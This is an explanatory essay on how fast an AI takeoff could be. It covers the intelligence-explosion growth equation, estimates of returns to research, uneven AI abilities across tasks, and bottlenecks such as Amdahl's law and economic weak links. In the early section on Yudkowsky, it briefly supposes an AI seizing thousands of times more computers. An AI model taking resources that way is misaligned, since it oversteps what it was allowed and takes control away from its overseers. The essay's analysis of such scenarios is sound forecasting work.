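# How uneven progress and physical bottlenecks affect the speed of AI takeoff

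## What do fast-takeoff models claim?

AI takeoff is the transition from AI systems that roughly match human experts to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Estimates of how long this would take range from hours to decades. The case for a fast takeoff is that AI research is itself intellectual work, so AI systems that do it well can help build better systems, which then do the research even better, creating a feedback loop.

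"Takeoff speed" can mean how quickly AI's abilities grow from human-expert level to superintelligence, or how quickly a superintelligent AI changes the world outside the laboratory. People who argue about takeoff speed often have different meanings in mind. Abilities could grow much faster than their effects spread. For example, a company might run a superintelligent system in its data centre for a year while hospitals and power stations carry on much as before. Fast-takeoff models are mostly about abilities. A claim about fast effects needs further premises about experiments, construction and regulation, so a person can consistently accept that abilities will grow quickly and reject the claim that the wider world will change quickly.

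### From Good to the present version

The argument goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good only implies in that passage that the process repeats, with each machine building the next. Good also doesn't say there how long each machine would take to design its successor.

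In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time between human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence. He called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives Bostrom's formula for thinking about which speed to expect, in which the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of work going into improving the system. Recalcitrance is high when a lot of that work adds only a little intelligence.

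Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had by then spent years arguing for a fast takeoff, with a jump in ability over weeks or hours. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared self-improvement to reinvesting the returns on a bond. Returns on a constant investment add up linearly, while reinvested returns compound. An AI that rewrites its own algorithms likewise uses each improvement to make further ones, and Yudkowsky thought this process would either peter out quickly or "go FOOM". Gradual progress would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which seemed to Yudkowsky very unlikely. *Hard Takeoff* also describes sudden jumps that don't require clever self-redesign. For instance, a slowly improving AI might rent or seize thousands of times more computers, and every later improvement would then apply to all of them.

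Yudkowsky did not think anyone could predict the curve mathematically, and was less committed to a takeoff of weeks than critics sometimes suppose. In *What I Think If Not Why* (2008), a list of positions, Yudkowsky wrote that the core argument would still hold if takeoff lasted two years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about a later debate with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, gives Yudkowsky's range as a few hours to a few years, depending on where the count starts.

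The current version of the claim describes a slower takeoff, and the people making it are much more closely involved in building AI. The deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. A takeoff of several months would count as moderate on Bostrom's 2014 scale, so "fast" now covers slower takeoffs than it did then. Chan and colleagues are also less confident than Good, who wrote "unquestionably". They write that preliminary evidence suggests an explosion is possible.

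Most of their attention goes to one variety. AI can improve through better hardware, meaning more and better chips, or through better software, which covers algorithms, training data, code and the way researchers organise their work. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the name software intelligence explosion to a runaway loop that runs on software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. Holding chips fixed is a way of isolating the question, since in practice companies would go on buying them. But it matters a great deal for speed. A company can put a better algorithm to work on its own research almost at once, whereas better chips wait on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. If software is enough, the slowness of chip plants does not protect anyone from a fast takeoff in abilities. (An industrial explosion is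 the physical counterpart, in which AI and robots build more robots, factories and chips at an accelerating rate.)

### The growth equation

Yudkowsky's either-or leaves open what decides between petering out and exploding. In 2013 Yudkowsky treated this as an open problem about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Economists already had a tool for a similar question. Charles Jones had published a model of how research effort turns into new ideas in 1995, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applied it to software. Chan and colleagues use the same model, in this form:

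dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. One common way to measure A is by how much computing power it takes to reach a given level of performance. If this year's methods need a third of the computing power that last year's needed, A has tripled. E is effective research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much output rises when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles the output, because they duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas get to find as the easy ones run out. In Bostrom's terms, E^λ is the optimization power and A^(β−1) is the recalcitrance.

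Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, E^λ / A^β. If people do all the research and their number stays constant, A rises but E does not, so growth slows. AI companies have avoided this slowdown by adding researchers and computing power, but the number of researchers they can hire does not depend on how good their software is.

Once AI systems do all the research, E is the amount of AI labour that the available chips can supply, which depends on A. If better software lets a model of the same ability run on half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. If it makes training more efficient instead, the company gets a more capable model from the same chips, and Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to that gain too. They call this second assumption potentially questionable, and it is, since nobody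 knows how many ordinary researchers a somewhat better one is worth. In both cases, E is proportional to A, so the growth rate in the equation becomes proportional to A^(λ−β).

If λ is larger than β, each improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If the two are equal, growth continues at a steady rate. If λ is smaller, AI systems still help to improve AI, but each round helps less than the last.

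Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Growth in the equation holds steady when E^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, which happens when quality doubles λ/β times for every doubling of effort. Under full automation, each doubling of quality also doubles effort. If r is 1.4, that doubling of effort is enough for 1.4 further doublings of quality, so growth speeds up. If r is 0.8, it is enough for only 0.8 of a doubling, so growth slows down.

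The automated workforce would also be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) per day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way. This assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's systems do, which could easily be wrong. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, there would be 200,000 automated researchers, far more than the thousands of researchers that frontier companies employ.

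### How large is r?

Ho and Whitfill (2025) give the main estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They studied three fields of AI for which they had estimates of the rate of software progress: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and estimated how much progress each doubling of effort had produced. Their central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9, above the threshold in every field.

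The estimates are very uncertain. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The other two run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71, so only the language-model interval lies entirely above 1. These intervals reflect only the uncertainty within the method. Paper counts miss ideas that cross from one field to another, as when language models borrowed a technique from computer vision. For output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field, rather than the yearly data they wanted. Chan and colleagues add that computing power grew rapidly over the same period, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from greater computing power, which would make the true r lower. However, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would make it higher.

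Ho and Whitfill also tried a second method, using OpenAI's spending on computing, its staff numbers and the rate of software progress since late 2022. If computing counts for two thirds of research input and staff for a third, they get an r just under 1. These estimates fall further if experiments need more chips, because in a software intelligence explosion the research labour multiplies while the number of chips stays fixed. Under one standard assumption about how labour and chips combine, Ho and Whitfill calculate that this cuts the effective value of r to a third of its original value, which takes all of their estimates below 1. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, which seems fair to me, but their basic model leaves compute out, so the headline range of 1.2 to 1.9 already assumes an answer to one of the main objections.

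### What the equation implies about speed

In one example, Chan and colleagues average the central estimates across the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each time A doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software advances now take to double training efficiency. The second doubling then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks.

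Progress becomes ten times as fast after roughly 8.5 doublings. Rounded up to nine, these doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace then takes about five weeks. Over the 17 months, software quality rises about 500-fold, compared with about 14-fold at a constant pace.

The result is sensitive to the inputs, and r alone does not determine it. If λ exceeded β by only 0.05, the same arithmetic would give about ten years for the tenfold speed-up. Yudkowsky thought such a gradual course very improbable, but it requires no fine-tuning beyond an r slightly above 1. The value of 1.40 for λ is also odd, since it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. Ho and Whitfill concede that this is unrealistic and that the data cannot determine the two exponents separately, though they hope the ratio is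 more reliable. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping the same ratio lengthens the 17 months to about 23. However, the example starts from today's pace and leaves out the sudden arrival of millions of automated researchers, which would shorten the time.

### What the equation leaves out

Setting E proportional to A assumes that AI does all of the research. If some necessary tasks still require people, more AI labour on the other tasks may help much less than the equation implies.

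The equation also has no term for steps that take a fixed time. It assumes that every improvement feeds into the next without delay, so the 17-month example produces an unlimited number of doublings before the end of month 19, which nobody in the debate believes would happen. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, and some discoveries have to come in sequence. Ord shows that such runaway growth is impossible unless the generation time, the time needed to go once round the loop in which AI improves AI, shrinks rapidly towards zero. The equation could still be roughly right about month 12, and how long it stays right depends on how far researchers can shorten the steps it leaves out.

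Progress also depends on evidence from the world, which is unusually easy to get in AI research. An AI agent can change a training method, run it and see whether the result improved, all inside a data centre. Chan and colleagues note that progress in biology may depend on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive. A 500-fold rise in software quality refers to how much AI labour a given stock of chips can supply. Ord therefore calls the process a "labour explosion", and regards it as something of a lower bound because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. Neither more labour nor more intelligence directly shortens a clinical trial, and Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much if experiments, supply chains and regulation keep their present pace.

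## How uneven is AI progress, and why?

The growth equation treats AI's ability as a single quantity, A, but real AI systems are excellent at some tasks and poor at others that look easier, and users often can't predict which. The business-school professor Ethan Mollick and several co-authors named this the "jagged frontier" in 2023. Jaggedness is the unevenness of an AI system's abilities across tasks, compared with a human's.

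The comparison with human abilities matters because those are uneven too. Most people recognise a face more easily than they multiply two six-digit numbers, and a model with the same pattern would count as smooth. A model may pass the best programmers years before it matches an ordinary adult at some other job. There is therefore no single moment when AI reaches "human level", and a takeoff that begins at human-expert ability begins at different times for different abilities.

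### Putting a number on it

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure this. For each task, they take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which describes how widely people's scores spread:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Capping z at a limit such as 3 in either direction keeps one extremely superhuman result from outweighing the others. The jaggedness index is then the standard deviation of the capped scores across all tasks. A model that beats people by the same margin on every task scores 0, and so does a model that is equally bad at every task.

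Their worked example compares two Google models on two benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 13.2 out of 15 on a mathematics contest where the human average is 6.24, putting it 1.99 standard deviations above that average. On a set of visual puzzles, it got 41% against a human average of 64.2%, or 1.02 standard deviations below. With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the standardized scores, here 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro improved a little at mathematics and a lot at the puzzles, so its index was lower, at 0.91.

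Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and it doesn't show that models' abilities are becoming more even. It covers only two tasks, and the mathematics scores compare the model with expert humans while the puzzle scores compare it with people in general. A perfect 15 on the contest is also only 2.5 standard deviations above the human average, so the mathematics score had almost no room left to rise, while the puzzle score had plenty. An index of unevenness built on such tests will tend to fall as models improve, even if their mathematical ability is moving further ahead of their other abilities.

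### Where AI is ahead and where it is behind

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons from nine existing benchmarks. In software, science questions and contest mathematics, the best models of mid-2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer through its screen, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months.

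Computer use was about two years behind software, and if both keep doubling every four months, it will stay about two years behind. A constant lag like this adds a fixed delay before AI can do everything. But if driving ability doubles only every 20 months, it will fall further and further behind. In five years it would improve 8-fold, while an ability that doubles every four months would improve about 33,000-fold. METR warns that these data are noisy. Driving is also only one physical skill, and because it doesn't involve handling objects, it is weak evidence about what robots can do with their hands.

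By late 2026, the horizons were far longer. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of such tasks is doubling every 3.6 months. Individual figures are imprecise. In January, METR (2026) put one model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over twenty.

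The week-long tasks come from METR's November update, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR also added tasks that call for judgment, and models did badly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, for example, that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, they produced none that its staff considered useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

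Progress is also uneven within a single job such as AI research, where agents can complete some tasks that last days but fail at many that last a few hours. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI released in November. Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models.

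Outside the AI companies, reliability is a persistent weakness. Mollick writes in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that models make up facts less often than they used to, but still too often for work that needs complete accuracy. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* cited findings that AI was failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. That failure rate seems surprising given week-long time horizons. One reason for the discrepancy is that METR's horizon is closer to what a new hire or remote contractor could do than to what an experienced employee does, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

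### Why some abilities run ahead

In mathematics and coding, unlike most work, a computer can often tell whether an answer is right. Tests show whether a program behaves correctly, and a proof checker shows whether each step of a proof follows. Tasks are called verifiable when a machine can check the results quickly and with little compute. They suit reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Because the marking is automatic, a company can repeat this millions of times. Newsroom America credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics, and notes that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined, as in choosing a new research direction.

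Checkability also affects what researchers measure, since almost every benchmark consists of tasks that are easy to set up and mark. METR points out that reinforcement learning can easily raise scores on such tasks, so benchmarks probably make AI look more capable than it is across ordinary work. But checkability can't explain all of the unevenness, because a computer can test much of the inference code that OpenAI's agents get wrong.

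The amount of training data differs just as widely between tasks. Language models first learn to predict text and code, which people have published in huge amounts, but hardly anyone records their every mouse movement or how hard their fingers press on a screwdriver. Scarce data could help explain why models lagged at operating computers, though METR mentions poor tools as another possibility, since 75% of failures on one benchmark were traced to inaccurate mouse clicks.

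A more traditional explanation for AI's weak physical skills is that evolution had far longer to perfect human perception and movement than algebra. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, doubts that this explains much. AI has made steady progress towards human level or beyond at recognising faces and producing language, which evolution also rewarded. The internet supplies billions of examples of both, which suggests that the amount of data available for a skill matters more than how long ago it evolved.

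Feedback can be clear but slow. A clinical trial gives a fairly definite answer about a drug, but only after years. Test latency is the time between trying something and learning whether it worked. One machine can go through 1,440 rounds of trial and error in a day if each answer takes a minute, but only twelve in a year if each takes a month. Running many trials in parallel yields more information per round but doesn't add rounds, which slows progress when each attempt depends on the result of the last. Self-driving software becomes harder to test as it improves, because failures become rarer and engineers need more miles on the road to find out whether their latest change helped.

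Progress is also uneven because companies choose what to train for. Mollick observes that mathematical ability improved rapidly once it had become an obvious barrier. OpenAI has publicly set itself the goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which gives it a strong reason to work on coding and experiment design before skills like nursing. Jaggedness therefore won't necessarily slow a takeoff, because a software intelligence explosion needs skill at AI research, which companies are pushing hardest to improve. Morris and colleagues suggest that spikes in coding and related skills could be a sign of recursive self-improvement. Still, a company will fix a weakness more slowly if it has no automatic way to check the model's work, little data and long waits for results.

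### Sudden surges or a rising tide?

On METR's tasks, a model's success rate falls steeply as the tasks get longer. So as models become able to handle longer tasks, they can go within a few years from nearly always failing at a given task to nearly always succeeding. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) calls this pattern a crashing wave and contrasts it with a rising tide, in which success improves gradually on short and long tasks together.

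To find out which pattern fits ordinary work, the MIT FutureTech team took 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and created about 12,000 concrete examples. Five language models, from a pool of 41, attempted each example. Workers with experience in the job gave the answers over 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the work without edits.

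Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, and 27% scored a 9, meaning they were better than an average worker's. Success rates ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair, a surprisingly narrow range given AI's reputation for unevenness.

Task length made little difference either. When a task took ten times as long, the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) fell by 0.27, which would take a 60% success rate down to about 53%. In METR's data, Mertens and colleagues estimated a fall of 1.08, which would take 60% down to about 34%. Neither METR's very short tasks nor plausible errors in the reported task lengths could explain the gap. They think the likelier explanation is that METR's tasks, such as finding a bug, mostly have definite answers, while their own are open-ended.

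Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from about 60% to above 70%. If that pace continued, success rates would reach 88–97% by 2030 on most of these tasks, though the team regards this as a fast scenario.

Their results also show that doubling times can be misleading. The time horizon, meaning the length of task that models could do at a given success rate, doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's latest figures, yet the failure rate took more than two years to halve. When success barely depends on task length, a small improvement in the success rate lengthens the time horizon a lot. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found a related problem when it reanalysed 228 of METR's own tasks: difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans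 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The MIT study is good evidence that AI progress in written work extends well beyond mathematics and code. It is much weaker evidence that AI's abilities are even overall, because its design excluded many of the tasks AI does worst. The team used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and excluded purely physical work. Each prompt contained all the information needed, and the models answered in at most 700 words. The study didn't test work such as tracking down a missing file or spending a month persuading colleagues.

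### Does the unevenness shrink as models improve?

In the MIT data, AI's unevenness across tasks changes little between older and newer models. Newer models improved on older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, and the gains were broadly similar across most job families. Larger models improved on smaller ones mainly on short tasks, so some ways of improving a model reduce unevenness less than others.

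Coey sees the gap between AI's best and worst performance widening across the full range of tasks, because the best keeps improving while every model so far still makes basic mistakes somewhere. Coey adds that judging AI by its worst results can seem cautious when it is actually incautious. If a very uneven system improves until its weakest ability reaches human level, its other abilities will by then be far beyond human level. The entrepreneur Tomas Pueyo, whose view Mollick discusses, is optimistic that jaggedness will eventually stop mattering, because AI's abilities keep growing while human ability stays mostly fixed. Mollick is less sure, because language models don't permanently learn from new tasks as people do. If that proves hard to fix, a model could be superhuman in many areas and still never cover everything people do.

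The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has also fallen at uneven rates. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of six benchmarks, up to early 2025. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50-fold. The steepest falls were recent, so they may not have lasted. Developers also sometimes tune models to benchmarks, which exaggerates the gains.

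*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses a broader measure and finds a much slower decline. It compares list prices across the market, weights them by how much people use each model, and adjusts for ability and speed. By this measure, prices fall 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold. The lowest price of reaching a fixed benchmark score can fall much faster than the prices of the models people actually buy. For the growth equation, the relevant price is the one that applies to AI research, because the number of automated researchers a company can run depends on the cost of the particular abilities they need. An average over all abilities could be far from that cost.

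### What happens when a weakness disappears?

What AI is useful for can change suddenly even when each of its abilities improves gradually. Mollick calls the one problem that holds back a whole system a "reverse salient", a term from the historian Thomas Hughes's work on how electrical systems developed. When a company fixes that problem, many uses can become practical at once.

Mollick gives the example of making slides. For over a year, models had been able to read a book and work out what a presentation about it should contain, but they had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro could draw coherent text and follow complicated instructions, so Google's NotebookLM application could produce each slide as a picture, in almost any style. Better images removed the obstacle for presentations, and Mollick expects the same for documents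 and other visual communication. His example is compatible with the MIT results, which concern separate tasks, because a finished job usually requires several tasks. How much one missing ability limits the value of the others is an economic question.

Other delays would remain even if the model were flawless, which distinguishes them from delays caused by its weaknesses. In clinical trials, doctors must recruit, treat and monitor patients, and the US drug regulator requires human review of applications. Mollick argues that if AI found ten times as many promising drugs, the rate of approval would become the limit.

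Some cases involve both. With careful prompting and support, GPT-4.1 took two days to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are thorough surveys of medical evidence. The researchers estimated this would normally take about twelve years of work. But the system couldn't open supplementary files or email scientists to ask for unpublished data, so a person still had to handle those cases. A developer could give an AI agent an email account, but it would still have to wait for the scientists to answer.

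## Do the tasks AI cannot do hold back the rest?

Suppose a research project takes ten hours, and AI can do nine hours of the work instantly but can't speed up the tenth. The project now takes one hour, so a researcher can finish ten projects in the time one used to take. Making the AI even faster wouldn't help, because its part of the work already takes no time. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and use it to calculate how much extra processors speed up a program when only part of it can use them.

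The largest gains come from automating the last tasks. Automating half the work doubles the speed, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. The step from 90% to 99% multiplies the speed by ten, as much as all the automation before it. A laboratory could hand most of its work to AI and see only a moderate acceleration, then speed up far more as AI takes over the remaining human tasks. The growth equation leaves out this stage because it applies only once people have no tasks left.

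Even the tenfold gain assumes that the researcher spends the saved time on the remaining work. Suppose a team has ten specialists who each handle one step of every project. If AI takes over nine steps and those nine specialists leave, the team finishes no more projects than before, because the tenth still works at the same pace. If the nine switch to the remaining step and do it equally well, output rises tenfold. At an AI company, the result would probably lie in between, because programmers who no longer need to write code can help decide which experiments to run, but not all of them will be good at it.

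### The Baumol effect

The economist William Baumol noticed in the 1960s that something similar happens to whole economies. When productivity rises in only some sectors, the others take up a growing share of spending and hold back overall growth. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* illustrates this with an economy that only writes think-pieces and constructs buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster, the economy may only double, because a think-piece is a poor substitute for a building. (It would about double if half the work went into each and people wanted the two in fixed proportions.) In real economies, televisions and food have become cheap, while health care and education have taken a larger share of people's incomes.

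Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in a 2017 paper. In their model, production and research each consist of many tasks that depend on one another, and machines gradually take over more of them. Growth can then depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The Gradient gives the example of a discovery that requires summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. Even if a machine could summarise every paper in a second, scientists would still have to do the pipetting. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises the 2017 paper, AI could in principle replace people in generating ideas and cause runaway growth, but sectors that are hard to improve keep growth bounded.

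The economist Matt Clancy, quoted in The Gradient, concludes that if people can't automate every part of invention, "we get no acceleration at all". That is true in the long run if the automated share of tasks stops rising. A laboratory that automates 90% of its tasks and then gets stuck makes a large one-off gain, after which the remaining human tasks again determine the rate of growth. But growth could accelerate before the share reaches 100% if the share keeps rising.

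### How well can one task stand in for another?

The examples so far use fixed proportions, but real work is more flexible. A laboratory with unlimited AI analysts could study each experiment more thoroughly, and might then need fewer experiments to make the same discovery. In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%.

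At σ = 0, extra work on one task cannot make up for a shortage of another, just as extra bicycle frames cannot make up for missing wheels. Between 0 and 1, it can partly make up for the shortage, but every task remains essential, and unlimited work on only some of them still produces finite output. At σ = 1 or above, unlimited work on any one task is enough for unlimited output.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out what this means for AI research. Suppose AI can do a share α (alpha) of the tasks, AI labour is unlimited, and all the human researchers move to the tasks that remain. Research output then can't exceed

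(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the same people would produce without AI. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive a matching formula for the case in which nobody moves. The exponent is then −σ/(1−σ), and a task's share of total cost takes the place of α. If tasks start out with equal costs, the two formulas differ by a factor of exactly 1/(1−α), which is the gain from moving people.

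| Tasks automated | σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, people stay where they are | 1 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 50%, people move | 2 | 2.7 | 6 |
| 90%, people stay where they are | 1 | 2.7 | 37 |
| 90%, people move | 10 | 27 | 370 |
| 99%, people move | 100 | 720 | 130,000 |

With 90% of tasks automated, the same laboratory could be 10 times or 370 times as productive, depending on σ, which nobody has measured for research. These are upper limits, and a real laboratory would need a great deal of AI labour to approach them. At σ = 0.61 with 90% automated, Tadepalli's formula gives about 70 times the original output if the AI labour is worth a hundred researchers for every human, and about 210 times if it is worth a thousand.

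Tadepalli takes 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of automation, which gives a plausible range of 0.17 to 0.83, and notes that no direct estimate exists for AI labour and human researchers. The figure is ultimately based on studies of how machines and workers replace each other across the economy. Jones and Tonetti use the same kind of study to justify 0.3. The average in one literature review is 0.3, while more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that such figures are too high for σ itself, because firms hand more tasks to machines when wages rise, and the measured substitution includes this shift even if the tasks are no more interchangeable than before.

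They also point out that the share of income going to computers fell from about 4.3% to 3.0% between the late 1990s and the 2020s, even though computing power grew immensely. We would expect this if σ is below 1, because the price of an abundant input then falls faster than its quantity grows. This is good evidence against treating computing as a substitute for everything else, but it can't distinguish a σ of 0.3 from one of 0.6, and it concerns the production of ordinary goods and services, not research.

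### Weak links in the economy

Jones and Tonetti call tasks that limit total output "weak links", and first measure how much they mattered in the past. They estimate that American businesses had automated about a third of their tasks by 1950 and 81% by 2023. Machines' productivity at their tasks grew 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's did. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving just as fast at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. Most growth came from automating more tasks, because the weak links soon limited how much output could rise from improving machines at the old ones.

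Jones and Tonetti estimated automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them in each period. If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, the machines' lead over people in private business would shrink from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1, so the 87% figure is less certain than it looks.

They then estimate how much AI could raise American GDP. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP. If AI did everything that software does today with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by about 2% at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1% at σ = 0.3. If AI did half of all paid human work, which accounts for about a third of GDP, with infinite productivity, GDP would still rise by only about 18% at σ = 0.3.

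Those figures are surprisingly low, partly because they assume that no one changes jobs. If the displaced half of the workforce moved to the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, the same equation would give a gain of nearly 50%. The software figure also covers only the tasks that software already does. It leaves out software taking over new tasks, the process that Jones and Tonetti credit with most past growth, so 2% is a poor guide to what much better software would do.

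In Jones and Tonetti's full model, automation raises output, some of the output pays for research, and research improves machines, which then take over more tasks. If machines keep improving at the rate seen across American business, annual growth rises only to about 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. These numbers come from a March 2026 draft, and Jones and Tonetti call them preliminary. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post from July, reports 13% growth by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30%, because they think automation will happen earlier than the model allows.

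Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that very little in the model is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve productivity on all tasks in preset proportions, whereas companies would have strong incentives to aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also lumps all ideas together, so AI research has no feedback loop of its own. Nor does it include digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment while the human population barely changes. Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them.

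At least one model lets automation keep ahead of the bottlenecks. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines' productivity on the next task to be automated keeps pace with their productivity on the tasks they have already taken over. The economy then approaches full automation even though its tasks complement one another. However, this is a long-run result, and the economy could take decades to get there.

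A bigger problem with using Jones and Tonetti's numbers to forecast AI takeoff is that they assume research uses the same mix of inputs as everything else the economy produces, so one process of automation covers both. They expect people to go on doing some tasks for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building. In their model, tasks like these slow research as well as GDP. But a company doesn't need more care workers to train a better language model. Weak links across the economy are therefore a strong reason to expect slower economic growth, but a much weaker reason to expect slower AI research.

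AI research also has weak links. Charles Jones, whose 1995 model underlies the growth equation, notes that computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones (2026) also warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may speed up the risks of AI while delaying the benefits. Breaking one link can break a chain, so an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could do great harm by helping someone hack the financial system.

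### Can research accelerate before AI does all of it?

Tadepalli applies the same kind of model to AI research, holding the numbers of chips and human researchers fixed. The standard growth equation treats units of research labour as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer-science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Under the same assumption, enough copies of a mediocre AI could replace a brilliant one.

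To avoid this, Tadepalli separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much useful work a given amount of computing delivers on those tasks. Efficiency therefore determines how many automated researchers a company can run. Doing the same task better also counts as efficiency.

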